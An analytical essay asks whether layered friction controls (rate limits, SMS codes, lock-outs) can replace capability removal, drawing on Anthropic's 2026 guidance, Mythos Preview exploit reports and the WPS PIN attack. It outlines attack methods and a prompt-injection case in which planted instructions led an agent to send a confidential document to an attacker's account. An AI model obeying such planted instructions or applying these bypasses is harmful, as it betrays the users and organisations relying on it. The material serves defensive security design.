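# Impossible or Only Tedious: Can Layered Friction Replace Removing a Capability in Defending Against Misuse?

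## The test and the controls it sorts

A security control is any measure that keeps people from using a computer system to do harm, such as a password, a firewall or a filter that checks an AI model's answers. One way to judge a control is to ask whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Removing a machine's network connection makes it impossible to break in over the network, while limiting password guesses to ten an hour still lets an attacker get in, mostly by waiting.

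Defenders have long relied on making attacks tedious, because human attackers get bored, cost money and have easier targets. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) says companies were "protected by friction", meaning that human experts were scarce and their work took time. AI models put that protection in doubt, since a model does not get bored and its owner can run many copies at once. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advised defenders to rely less on friction.

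### The April 2026 recommendations

The advice appeared on 10 April in Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a list of recommendations for corporate security teams. The relevant part assumes that an intruder already has a foothold in the company's network and deals with how far the intruder can get from there.

Anthropic names four controls whose value comes from friction:

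- Extra pivot hops are further machines that the intruder must take over, one after another, on the way to the machine that matters.
- A rate limit caps how many requests a system accepts in a given period, for example login attempts per minute.
- A non-standard port is an unusual network address number for a service. Each common service has a conventional number, so an administrator who picks another makes the service harder to find, though no harder to enter.
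- SMS-based multi-factor authentication requires the user to type in a code from a text message as well as a password.

Anthropic prefers three other controls to these. A hardware-bound credential is a secret key that never leaves a particular device, so an attacker who has tricked an employee out of a password still lacks the key needed to log in. An expiring token is a digital pass that the server accepts only for a short time, so a stolen copy soon stops working. The third control is the absence of a network path between systems. In Anthropic's example, an intruder who has taken over the server that builds a company's software should have no way to query the company's production databases from there.

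Anthropic's reason is that the preferred controls "hold even when the attacker has unlimited patience". An attacker who can repeat dull steps forever will eventually finish any task made up of them.

A friction control leaves the harmful action possible but adds time, money, skill or effort. A hard barrier is a control that no feasible number of attempts can get through while its stated assumptions hold. The definition needs the word "feasible" because anyone can in principle guess any key with enough attempts, and it needs the assumptions because a key stored in a chip protects nothing if the chip leaks it.

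Capability removal means taking away the tool, permission, network path or knowledge that a harmful action needs. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and defenses, lists this ordinary practice under *Disable or Remove Feature or Program*. The entry includes the example of a company removing Flash Player from every employee's computer once the program reaches its end of life. Removal often produces a hard barrier, but the two are not the same. Strong encryption is a hard barrier that doesn't remove anything, and deleting one program achieves little if another on the same machine does the same job.

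Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which controls it had seen hold and which it had seen degrade, but it published no measurements for individual controls. The ranking is therefore expert judgment from a company that also sells AI models to defenders. At least one entry, SMS codes, fits the sorting awkwardly. Anthropic itself warns small organizations that attackers can intercept these codes. Interception exploits a flaw in the control instead of working through tedious steps, and a patient human could do it as well as a machine could.

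### From a remark to a rule

The distinction had appeared three days earlier in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post about an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The post suggested that defenders might need to reexamine measures that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". It added that mitigations that work mainly by friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers with such a model. The claim made on 10 April was unqualified: the same mitigations "are much less effective".

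The remark closes a passage about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that passage is less clear-cut than the rule later drawn from it. Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers. One is W^X, a rule that a region of memory may be changed or run as code, but never both. The other is KASLR (kernel address space layout randomization), which randomizes where the kernel keeps its code and data, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting.

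A few paragraphs earlier, however, the same post describes how Mythos Preview got past KASLR. The model used one flaw to read the kernel's memory and work out the layout, then another to change the data that determines who has administrator rights. KASLR stops a blind write only while the layout stays secret, and the first flaw revealed the layout.

The passage also reports that Mythos Preview found Linux flaws an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that an attack can't succeed by defeating only one. This is limited evidence, since it concerns one model in the spring of 2026, and that model's failure doesn't prove that nobody can succeed. Still, the post that introduced the distinction reports both a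 "hard" measure that failed and a stack of layers that worked.

In May, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) turned the remark into a design rule. It is a guide for companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. Zero trust is the principle that a system should verify every request, even those from inside its own network. According to the critical review *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the US government's zero trust standard, drew attention to one question in the guide: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" The guide advises companies that are in doubt to remove a capability instead of throttling it. Pomerium, which sells access software, says in its summary, *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, that controls that offer only friction no longer meet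 even the guide's minimum standard.

The guide also makes a stronger assumption about the attacker, which the commentary *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* reports as unlimited patience and a near-zero cost per attempt. A machine with unlimited patience can still cost money to run. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* raises this objection, noting that AI companies charge for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and that the reviewer keeps hitting spending limits in his own experiments. He concedes that the assumption is "probably true enough" for now, and calls the test the most useful thing in a document that he otherwise treats as an advertisement. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because if each attempt costs money, enough required attempts will exhaust somebody's budget, so friction still has some value.

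Others accepted the question but disagreed about the answers. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists credential rotation, the regular replacement of passwords and keys, among the controls that merely create friction, alongside rate limits and the division of a network into segments. Yet rotation closely resembles the expiring token, which Anthropic says passes the test. The commentary on the guide goes further, arguing that the guide's own baseline recommendation, the bearer token, fails the test. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so an attacker who copies one that lasts an hour has up to an hour to use it, and software can do a great deal in that time.

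Expiry makes a stolen pass less useful without making the theft impossible. Binding the pass to a device would stop the copy from working at all. To sort an expiring token, one has to know what it is tied to and how much its holder can do before it expires.

### Work factor and safes

None of this began with AI. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that security engineers still cite, among them least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. (The paper's glossary gives "capability" a technical sense, an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use some object. Capability removal uses the word in the everyday sense of being able to do something.)

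From the analysts of physical security they also took the idea of a work factor, the cost of getting around a mechanism, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a password of four letters. The number of possibilities is

26⁴ = 456,976.

Someone typing each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. The number of guesses is the same, but each one takes the computer's user far less time and effort, which is the kind of change Anthropic thinks AI has made.

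Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the idea applied only imperfectly to computers. For many mechanisms, there is no attack effort to count, because defeating them by systematic attack "may be logically impossible". An attacker must instead wait for a hardware fault or search for an implementation mistake, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. They also warned that concentrating narrowly on mechanisms of this kind can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

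A modern case from the tests of Mythos Preview involves a flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. An attacker could reach the flaw only with a request that carried the right identifier, and finding the identifier by brute force meant up to 2³² tries, about 4.3 billion. The model found that some of these servers would answer a certain query from anyone, and that the answer revealed nearly everything that went into the identifier, so a few guesses were enough. Carlini and colleagues had asked the model only to find flaws and write exploits for them, and had given it no hint of this shortcut.

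The count of four billion guesses was correct but had little to do with the attack cost, which is everything an attacker must spend to succeed, including on failed attempts. A work factor that a defender calculates is at best an upper limit on attack cost, because there may be an easier way around the control. Looking for one is tedious work of the sort that models now do.

Safe makers have long dealt with this openly. The standard for burglary-resistant safes from UL (2009), the American testing organization, sorts them into classes such as TL-15, TRTL-30 and TXTL-60X6. The letters stand for the means of attack (tools, torches, explosives), and NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities command, explains that the number after TL is the minutes of resistance, typically 15, 30 or 60.

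According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the test for the lowest of these ratings has two skilled testers attack the door with hand tools, drills and pressure devices. The door fails if they open it or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The fifteen minutes on the label count only the time a tool is in use, so the whole attack can take much longer.

No class in the standard means that a safe cannot be opened. A buyer pays for minutes of delay, which are useful if someone will arrive before they run out. Every one of these safes would count as friction on Anthropic's test, which is a reason to be careful about dismissing a control as mere friction.

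### Two settings

People apply the test in two different settings. The April recommendations address the first, in which attackers use AI as a tool against ordinary computer systems. The defender owns the network and can delete a route, revoke a permission or switch off a server that nobody needs. To help with this, Anthropic suggests giving a model read access to a company's code and traffic logs so that it can list unused entry points and explain what removing each would affect.

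The other setting is misuse of an AI model itself. Misuse means deliberately using a system to cause harm that its owner or developer means to prevent, such as by asking a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital. The defense is a safeguard pipeline, which consists of the language model, its refusal training, and the filters that check requests and answers. Carlini and colleagues were referring to this setting when they wrote that Anthropic still needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models like Mythos Preview, which it had released only to a limited group.

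A network engineer can cut the link between two servers and leave the rest of the network alone, but it is far from obvious how to remove the ability to attack software from a model like Mythos Preview and leave its other abilities alone. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without Anthropic training the model specifically for it. The improvements that make the model better at exploiting flaws also make it better at repairing them.

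A company's own AI agents belong to both settings. The model inside an agent may be open to misuse, while what the agent can reach depends on ordinary permissions and network routes the company controls. The company can narrow these, but Anthropic points out that traditional access controls will not prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

Removing a capability also has a downside in both settings, because legitimate users want it. In Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warns that employees who get a flat "no" to AI agents adopt them anyway, out of the security team's sight. The ban then prevents the security team from monitoring the agents without stopping their use.

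Removing a capability is the preferred defense, but it is often difficult or impossible. The defender may instead have only measures such as a rate limit, a filter and a second login step, each of which an attacker can get past with some effort. The question is whether enough of these measures together can protect as well as removal would, or whether they only delay an automated attacker that will eventually succeed if it keeps trying.

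## What makes an action impossible

Whether friction can replace removal depends on what "impossible" means. An action can be called impossible because no path to it exists, because finding the path would require a search too long for anyone to finish, or because the system stops accepting attempts before a lucky guess becomes likely.

### Missing paths, endless searches and capped attempts

An action can be impossible because the path it needs is missing. If no network route leads from a company's build server to its database, no request an intruder sends from the build server will reach the database. A function can also be missing. Nobody can make a reporting tool delete records if its code has no delete operation. Patience and money don't help in either case, because the attacker has no working step to repeat. The risk is that a forgotten path still exists. Anthropic therefore advises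 companies to keep an inventory of every internet-facing machine and service, since nobody can defend a system they don't know about.

Cryptography relies on searches. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so the number of possible keys is

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Anyone can start guessing a 128-bit key. Suppose, to favor the attacker, that one cent buys a billion billion guesses (10¹⁸). Trying every key would then cost about $3.4 × 10¹⁸, roughly thirty thousand times the world's annual economic output. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, but even half that cost is unaffordable. If the price of a guess halved every year for twenty years, the full search would still cost around $3 trillion, and the defender could cancel each year's halving by adding one bit to the key.

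When cryptographers call an attack impossible, they mean that it is so tedious that it would take more computing than anyone could buy. An encryption key and a hidden port number both make the attacker search, and they differ only in how long the search takes. The search for an encryption key is so long that AI does nothing to make it feasible, because an attacker that never tires still has to make the guesses.

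The arithmetic holds only if the key is random and the software uses it correctly. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private traffic. The mistakes were in the code, not the mathematics, so an attacker could exploit them without guessing a key.

An attempt cap limits the total number of tries, and it can make even a short code strong. A six-digit code has a million possible values, which a computer could run through in moments if the system let it. If the system allows ten tries and then refuses all others, the chance of success is at most

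10 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 100,000.

Some chance remains, but waiting doesn't increase it. The figure holds only for random codes, since people who choose their own tend to pick the same few. It also depends on what the cap counts. Suppose that an attacker has stolen 100,000 passwords and that the system allows ten tries at the code on each account. The chance of getting into at least one account is then

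1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Each owner is still quite safe, while the company should expect to lose an account.

### Five questions to ask of a control

These distinctions suggest a procedure for sorting controls:

1. Name the action. "Breaking into the account" is too vague to test, whereas "logging in from another country with a stolen password" is specific enough.
2. List every path to the action.
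3. State the assumption on which each control rests.
4. Ask what one more attempt gains the attacker.
5. Ask whether the attacker can avoid the control altogether.

Listing the paths is usually the hardest part. Security engineers aim for complete mediation, meaning that every access passes through a check, and it helps to find a point where all the paths meet. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) discusses AI agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense because the effect of a click depends on the page. A system called ceLLMate instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show the effects of the clicks in a form that a rule can describe.

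Controls that look similar can differ in whether another attempt helps an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast the hardware rule that some memory can never run as code with a model that correctly denies unauthorized requests 99% of the time. The hardware blocks the thousandth attempt just as it blocks the first. Against the model, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts seldom are, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than 63%.

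The FreeBSD attack from the Mythos Preview tests shows why the assumptions need writing down. Compilers can insert a stack canary, a value placed beside a block of memory so that the program can detect an overwrite. FreeBSD's kernel used a version that covers only functions containing character arrays. The vulnerable function stored its data in an integer array, so the compiler added no canary. Someone listing the kernel's defenses would have included canaries, and Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have thought canaries made the flaw unexploitable.

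### SMS codes and security keys

Suppose an attacker tries to log in remotely to someone else's account with a stolen password. If the site also asks for a code sent by text message, a cap on attempts makes guessing the code hopeless. But the attacker can set up a fake login page, capture the code when the victim types it in, and pass it on to the real site. Or they can persuade the phone company to transfer the victim's number to them. The control works only if nobody but the owner receives the code and the owner types it only into the real site.

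A hardware security key is a small device that holds a secret and signs a challenge from a site to prove it has that secret. The signature depends on the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a signature made on a fake page won't work on the real site, no matter how many victims the attacker fools.

The best-known measurements of this difference come from Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They studied the extra proofs of identity that Google demands when a login looks suspicious. Using separate records of stolen credentials, they went back through logins from early 2018 and picked out the ones that came from hijackers. This gave them 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out particular people. They then counted the share of challenges that the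 hijacker did not pass:

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by SMS | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Hardware security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | two attempts, both failed |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Stating the registered phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
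| Stating the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | too few cases |

SMS codes stopped every bot in the sample but let through about a quarter of the challenges in targeted attacks. Because the same control was close to a barrier against bots but only an inconvenience to targeted attackers, it makes little sense to call a control "hard" without naming the attack. The figure for bots may also overstate the protection, since Doerfler and colleagues caution that some bots only check whether a password works and never try the challenge.

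Google (2019) gave slightly different figures in its public summary of the research, reporting that adding a recovery phone number to an account blocked up to 100% of bots, 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 66% of targeted attacks.

Part of the protection also came from attackers giving up. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine challenges, and unsuccessful ones involved between one and twelve before the attackers stopped. If each SMS challenge independently had a 24% chance of letting the attacker in, an attacker who tried five would get in about 75% of the time. The challenges aren't actually independent, since some victims will never hand over a code.

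Doerfler and colleagues conclude that security keys give "the only 100% guarantee" against remote password theft. Their data are too thin to support this claim, with only two targeted attempts and error margins of 25 points or more on the other figures. The way the keys work is a better reason to believe it, at least for phishing. Google's experience adds a little support. Thubron reports in *Google says none of its employees have been phished* that the company knew of no account takeovers among more than 85,000 employees after it made keys compulsory in early 2017. However, this is the company's own statement, and it doesn't include how many attackers tried.

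All of these numbers predate current AI models. In 2026 ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, advised companies to replace SMS codes on privileged and financial accounts with hardware keys or other logins built on FIDO2, the open standard for phishing-resistant login. ISACA based this advice on how such logins work and offered no new trial of them. The more recent evidence is mostly about attackers who get in without being asked for the key.

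### Ports, rate limits and memory

Moving a service to a non-standard port makes an attacker search 65,536 port numbers. This takes just over a minute at a thousand probes a second, and the attacker may not need to search at all, because public indexes list the results of internet-wide scans. A defender who relies on this measure is assuming that nobody will bother to look. If there is no network route to the service, however, an attacker can't reach it by probing more.

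A missing route blocks access only if no third machine connects to both sides. Anthropic recommends that companies refuse every incoming connection that nobody has explicitly allowed, which makes this condition easier to maintain because a forgotten service starts out unreachable. It also recommends that each service check callers' cryptographic identities and accept only those on its list, so that a route added by mistake doesn't let other callers in. Anthropic treats network segmentation as a backstop to these checks.

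Suppose a site uses six-digit PINs that never change and has a rate limit of ten guesses an hour for each account. Trying every PIN for one account takes 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. But an attacker who works on 1,000 accounts at once makes 10,000 guesses an hour and can expect the first success after about 100 hours, or four days. If the site instead allows ten guesses in total for each account, the same attacker gets only 10,000 guesses, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1%, however long the attacker waits.

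Caps have a drawback that rate limits mostly avoid. Anyone who knows a username can use up the ten tries on purpose and lock the owner out, so the site needs a way to unlock the account. If it restores the ten tries every morning, the cap becomes a rate limit.

Randomizing the memory layout protects a system only while the layout stays secret. Mythos Preview used a flaw in Linux to read the layout, and Carlini and colleagues mention another case in which the kernel deliberately disclosed one of its own memory addresses to ordinary programs. A single such address may be all the attacker needs, however random the layout is.

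Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go are designed to remove the attack path instead. Their compilers and runtime checks stop a program from writing outside its own memory, so the blind write that a random layout is supposed to thwart should not occur. Anthropic recommends these languages for new code but doesn't ask companies to rewrite all their existing code.

Even a program written in a memory-safe language can have flaws that corrupt memory. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" and handle memory directly, and other safe languages have similar features. Cloud companies depend on virtual machine monitors, programs that let several customers' virtual computers share one physical machine and keep them apart. A monitor needs unsafe operations because code that communicates with hardware has to use raw memory addresses. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these operations in a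 memory-safe monitor already in commercial use. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine write outside its bounds into the host program's memory.

An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview failed to turn it into a working takeover, although Carlini and colleagues think it could form part of a longer chain of exploits. Rust had confined memory errors to the unsafe parts of the program without making them impossible. That still helps a lot, because reviewers know where to look. But the defence assumes that the unsafe parts contain no mistakes, which is harder to be confident of than the program being written in Rust.

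### Going around the barrier

Even a barrier that no one can break may protect nothing if there is an easier way in. Login systems nearly always have one, because people lose what they need to log in. Doerfler and colleagues found that users enrolled in two-factor login passed only 67% of the challenges that asked for a security key, often because they didn't have it with them. Any company that hands out keys therefore needs a procedure for people without one, and the login is no more secure than that procedure.

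Google closed off part of this route. A hijacker who failed a login challenge could not switch to a weaker kind. Google accepted weak proofs, such as the account's creation date, only during recovery and only for accounts without two-factor login. Many companies leave recovery to a help desk. ISACA cites MGM Resorts in 2023 and Marks & Spencer in 2025 as cases in which attackers got past sophisticated login systems by deceiving people. It recommends that companies design the recovery procedure before distributing any keys, and that help-desk staff call back on a verified number before resetting anything.

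Attackers can also get around a hardware key by waiting until the user has logged in. After a successful login, the server gives the browser a session token, which saves the user from logging in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token gets access without a password or a key. According to SANS, a security training organization, identity attacks and token theft accounted for 31% of breaches of Microsoft 365, the office software. Attackers steal tokens by using malware that collects them from infected computers, by setting up proxy sites between the user and the real service, and by abusing the login method meant for devices without a keyboard. A hardware key defeats the proxy site, but it can't protect a token that malware copies after login.

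Exceptions are a further weakness. Beyond Identity's *The Attacker Gave Claude Their API Key*, a blog post from a company that sells hardware-bound logins, gives an example. Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, runs in a virtual machine that blocks most outgoing connections but has to reach Anthropic's own service. In the attack, planted instructions led the agent to send a confidential loan document to the attacker's account on that service. The network rule worked as designed, but it did not stop the transfer because the victim and the attacker both had accounts at the one allowed destination. The designers had blocked connections to unknown addresses, but they needed to prevent the document from reaching a stranger.

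Finally, the program that enforces the rule may contain a mistake. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found web applications that let people log in without the password or the two-factor code. These were logic errors, which memory-safe languages don't prevent, and a hardware key doesn't help if the site fails to check for it.

### Do short-lived bearer tokens pass?

The hardest case for the procedure is the short-lived bearer token, which Anthropic itself recommends. In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Dick Hardt objects that the token fails the test in Anthropic's guide because there is still a secret to steal.

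Whether he is right depends on the kind of theft. Expiry is a real barrier against old leaks, provided that the server checks the date. If an attacker finds a token in an old log file or a copy of the company's source code, and the token expired last month, it is useless however long the attacker keeps trying. Permanent keys give no such protection, and Anthropic warns that they are among the first things an attacker will find when using a model to read code.

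Suppose the attacker controls the machine the agent runs on. They can copy each token as it arrives, use it immediately from somewhere else, and copy the next one when it expires. In this case, expiry only adds a chore that a script can do, so Hardt's objection is correct.

His remedy is proof of possession. The agent signs every request with a private key that never leaves it, and the server rejects any request without a valid signature. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Hardt has an interest in this remedy because he promotes his own protocol, specified in the IETF draft *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), in which the agent signs each request. The draft is only a proposal to the internet's standards body, but proof of possession doesn't depend on this protocol. A token that expires soon and works only with the agent's key would deal with both thefts.

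The guide is less inconsistent than the objection makes it seem. By Hardt's own account, it recommends that companies with stricter needs move from short-lived tokens to connections in which both sides prove who they are, and then to credentials bound to hardware. He objects that it reserves these steps for advanced users when the flaw affects everyone. That seems fair, because the guide presents "impossible, or just tedious?" as a question for every control.

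An intruder who controls an agent while it is running can't take its signing key, but may be able to make the agent sign anything. Hardt considers the larger gap to be that companies give an agent access to "the payments tool" when they should approve particular payments. In his example, an agent may move at most $3,000, to one named payee, once, before Friday. An intruder who took over that agent could still trigger the payment, but only once and only to the payee the owner had chosen.

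## Whether stacked obstacles add or multiply

Few systems rely on a single control. Defense in depth is old advice, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Stacked layers sometimes multiply an attacker's work and sometimes only add to it. The usual argument for layers is that their failure rates multiply, so three layers that each let through one attack in a hundred should together let through one in a million. When the work only adds up, getting past all three takes 300 attempts.

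### Two ways of counting

Take a single layer that each attempt gets past with probability p. The attacker makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them where they started. The expected number of attempts E therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E,

which gives E = 1/p. A layer that lets through one attempt in 100 takes 100 attempts on average.

Now put n layers in a row, with chances p1, p2 and so on up to pn. Assume that every attempt has to get past all of them, that the layers fail independently, and that a failed attempt teaches the attacker nothing. An attempt then succeeds with probability p1 × p2 × … × pn, and the expected number of attempts is

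1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn).

The count is very different if the attacker gets stage feedback, meaning information about which layer stopped an attempt, and if whatever got past a layer once will get past it again. The attacker can then work on the first layer until they find a way through, keep it, and move on to the second. The expected number of attempts is

1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pn.

Here are the two cases for an invented system with three layers, each of which an attempt gets past once in 100 tries, at a price of $0.10 an attempt:

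| | All layers at once | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Expected cost | $100,000 | $30 |
| Chance of success within ten attempts | 0.001% | 0.011% |

The last row shows the effect of capping attempts at ten. An attacker who takes the layers one at a time still needs three of the ten attempts to succeed, which is unlikely when each has a 1% chance. A designer who can enforce this cap hardly needs to care which column applies. Without a cap, the attack in the right-hand column takes less than one three-thousandth as many attempts as the other.

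When an attacker can get past the layers one at a time, the work adds, and the hardest layer accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose the chances of getting past three layers are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Passing all three at once would take ten million attempts on average. Passing them one at a time would take 10,110, including 10,000 for the hardest layer.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the contrast with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who turns the dials blindly has to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about 500 tries. Simon used the example to explain that people can solve problems that look hopelessly large because they usually get signs of progress along the way.

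Andrew Lohn has worked out both cases for computer networks. In a blockade, as Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, calls it, the defender hopes that no attacker gets past every layer. If n independent layers each fail with probability p and N attackers each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

Layers can be surprisingly weak individually and still protect well together. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers breaches them all is about 0.1%. Keeping the chance that low against a million attackers takes only 25 such layers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) draws the hopeful conclusion from results like this that a few more defenses can make up for an enormous increase in attacks.

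The 2025 paper also covers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays broken once they have broken it. Such an attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before breaking the last layer. (Lohn counts only failures, so the result is one lower per layer than the sum above.) For the 25 layers that held off a million attackers, this gives about 33 failures, so one attacker who remembers what worked would need fewer than 60 attempts in total on average. Lohn's hope for defenders in that case is to detect and catch the attacker during those attempts, rather than rely on the layers to stop them.

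### The Wi-Fi PIN

Wi-Fi Protected Setup, an industry scheme from 2007, let people connect a device to a wireless router by typing an eight-digit PIN, often printed on the router's label. The last digit was a checksum calculated from the other seven, so there were 10,000,000 possible PINs.

The router did not check the PIN in one go. A device first proved that it knew the first four digits and then that it knew the rest, and if either proof failed, the router broke off the exchange with an error message. Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, pointed out that the moment at which the error arrived revealed which half was wrong. An attacker could find the first half in at most 10,000 tries, keep it, and find the remaining three unknown digits in at most 1,000 more:

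10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

Viehböck wrote a program to do this and ran it on routers from several makers. Each attempt took about 1.3 seconds, so on a router that didn't limit attempts, trying every possibility took less than four hours, and the average search took half that.

He also calculated how long the search would take if the router locked the attacker out for a while after a few failures. The right-hand column below applies the same timings to a router that checks the whole PIN at once:

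| Lock-out rule | Longest search, halves checked separately | Longest search, whole PIN at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 150 days |
| 1 minute after 3 failures | 2.7 days | 6.8 years |
| 1 hour after 10 failures | 46 days | 115 years |
| 1 hour after 5 failures | 92 days | 229 years |

A lock-out is a friction control, and its value depended on how the router checked the PIN. A limit of five tries an hour would have been ample if an attacker had to search ten million PINs. But routers gave feedback on the first half of the PIN, which made the search much shorter, and Viehböck thought the same limit might not stop a determined attacker, since a router typically runs for months. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) also lists both the first-half feedback and the lack of a proper lock-out on many routers as faults.

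One Linksys model disabled its PIN feature for hours after somewhere between 2 and 150 failed attempts. Viehböck considered this a bug, because anyone could use it to disable the feature, but it was also the closest thing to an attempt cap in his tests. Ten guesses have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a PIN that is checked as a whole, and about a five-in-a-million chance if it is checked in two halves, so a cap of ten would have made the design flaw nearly harmless. He advised owners to remove the capability by switching the feature off where the router allowed it.

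Siles (2011), in *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN Brute Force Vulnerability*, compared the PIN's flaw with that of LANMAN, an earlier Windows password format that also split a secret into two halves that an attacker could test separately.

### Feedback matters when the attacker can keep something

This problem arises in logins that ask for several proofs of identity, such as a password and a code. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the payment card industry's security rules, says in *Multi-Factor Authentication* (2017) that a login should not reveal whether any one proof was right until the user has presented all of them. Otherwise, an intruder faces a series of single-proof logins. By this standard, a site that accepts the password before asking for a code uses "multi-step" authentication, not multi-factor.

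The council has since replaced that document, according to its announcement *PCI SSC Releases New Guidance on Authentication and Cryptography*. In a less strict FAQ answer, the PCI Security Standards Council (2024) now accepts logins that confirm one proof before asking for the next. It still recommends either giving no feedback until the end or checking first the proof that changes with every session.

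The advice about order makes a large difference. Suppose a login requires a password that an attacker guesses correctly once in 10,000 tries and a random six-digit code that changes with every try. The site shows after each step whether the entry was right.

If the login system checks the password first, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries to find the password and then, reusing it, about 1,000,000 more to hit a code, for a total of about 1,010,000. If the system checks the code first, the attacker has to hit a fresh code, which takes about 1,000,000 tries, for every password they test. The total is then 10,000 × 1,000,000, or about ten billion.

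The attacker gets the same feedback in either order. With the code first, however, passing the first step doesn't help on the next attempt, which needs a new code. The difficulty of the layers adds only when the attacker can both recognize progress and keep it. An attacker who can't tell which part of a failed attempt worked, or who loses the partial success, has to start over.

Real systems usually combine obstacles that add with obstacles that multiply. An intruder who takes over a machine inside a company's network knows immediately that the attack worked, and can stay there while looking for a way into the next machine. Ten such hops therefore take roughly ten times as much effort as one, which is why Anthropic was right to count extra pivot hops as friction.

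### Layers that fail together

So far the layers have failed independently, and in practice they often don't. A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several layers together. Let q be the chance that an attempt hits such a flaw. The chance of getting through n layers in one attempt is then

q + (1 − q)(p1 × p2 × … × pn).

In the three-layer example, the product is one in a million. If one attempt in 1,000 hits a flaw that defeats every layer, the total chance of success per attempt is about 1 in 1,000. The expected cost then falls from $100,000 to about $100, and the chance of success within ten attempts rises from 0.001% to 1%. Adding more layers with the same flaw makes no difference, because the total can never be smaller than q.

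Common causes of failure tend to be mundane. The council's 2017 guidance describes a user whose one-time codes arrive in an email account that has the same password as the login, so anyone who learns the password has both proofs. In another example, a laptop's login gives access to both a saved password and the program that generates the codes. In each case, an intruder would have to defeat only one of the two layers the company would list.

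Reliability engineers allow for shared causes of failure even when nobody is attacking. They use the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines as the probability, when one channel fails, that a common cause takes out the others too. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 starts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million starts. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about once in 20,000, so adding the second pump makes total failure about 20 times rarer instead of 1,000 times.

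There may be no single identifiable flaw, only a general tendency to fail on the same attempts. For two layers that face the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that both fail:

p1 × p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It takes very little correlation to spoil the product. Two layers that each fail once in 100 attempts should fail together once in 10,000. With ρ at only 0.1, they fail together about once in 917.

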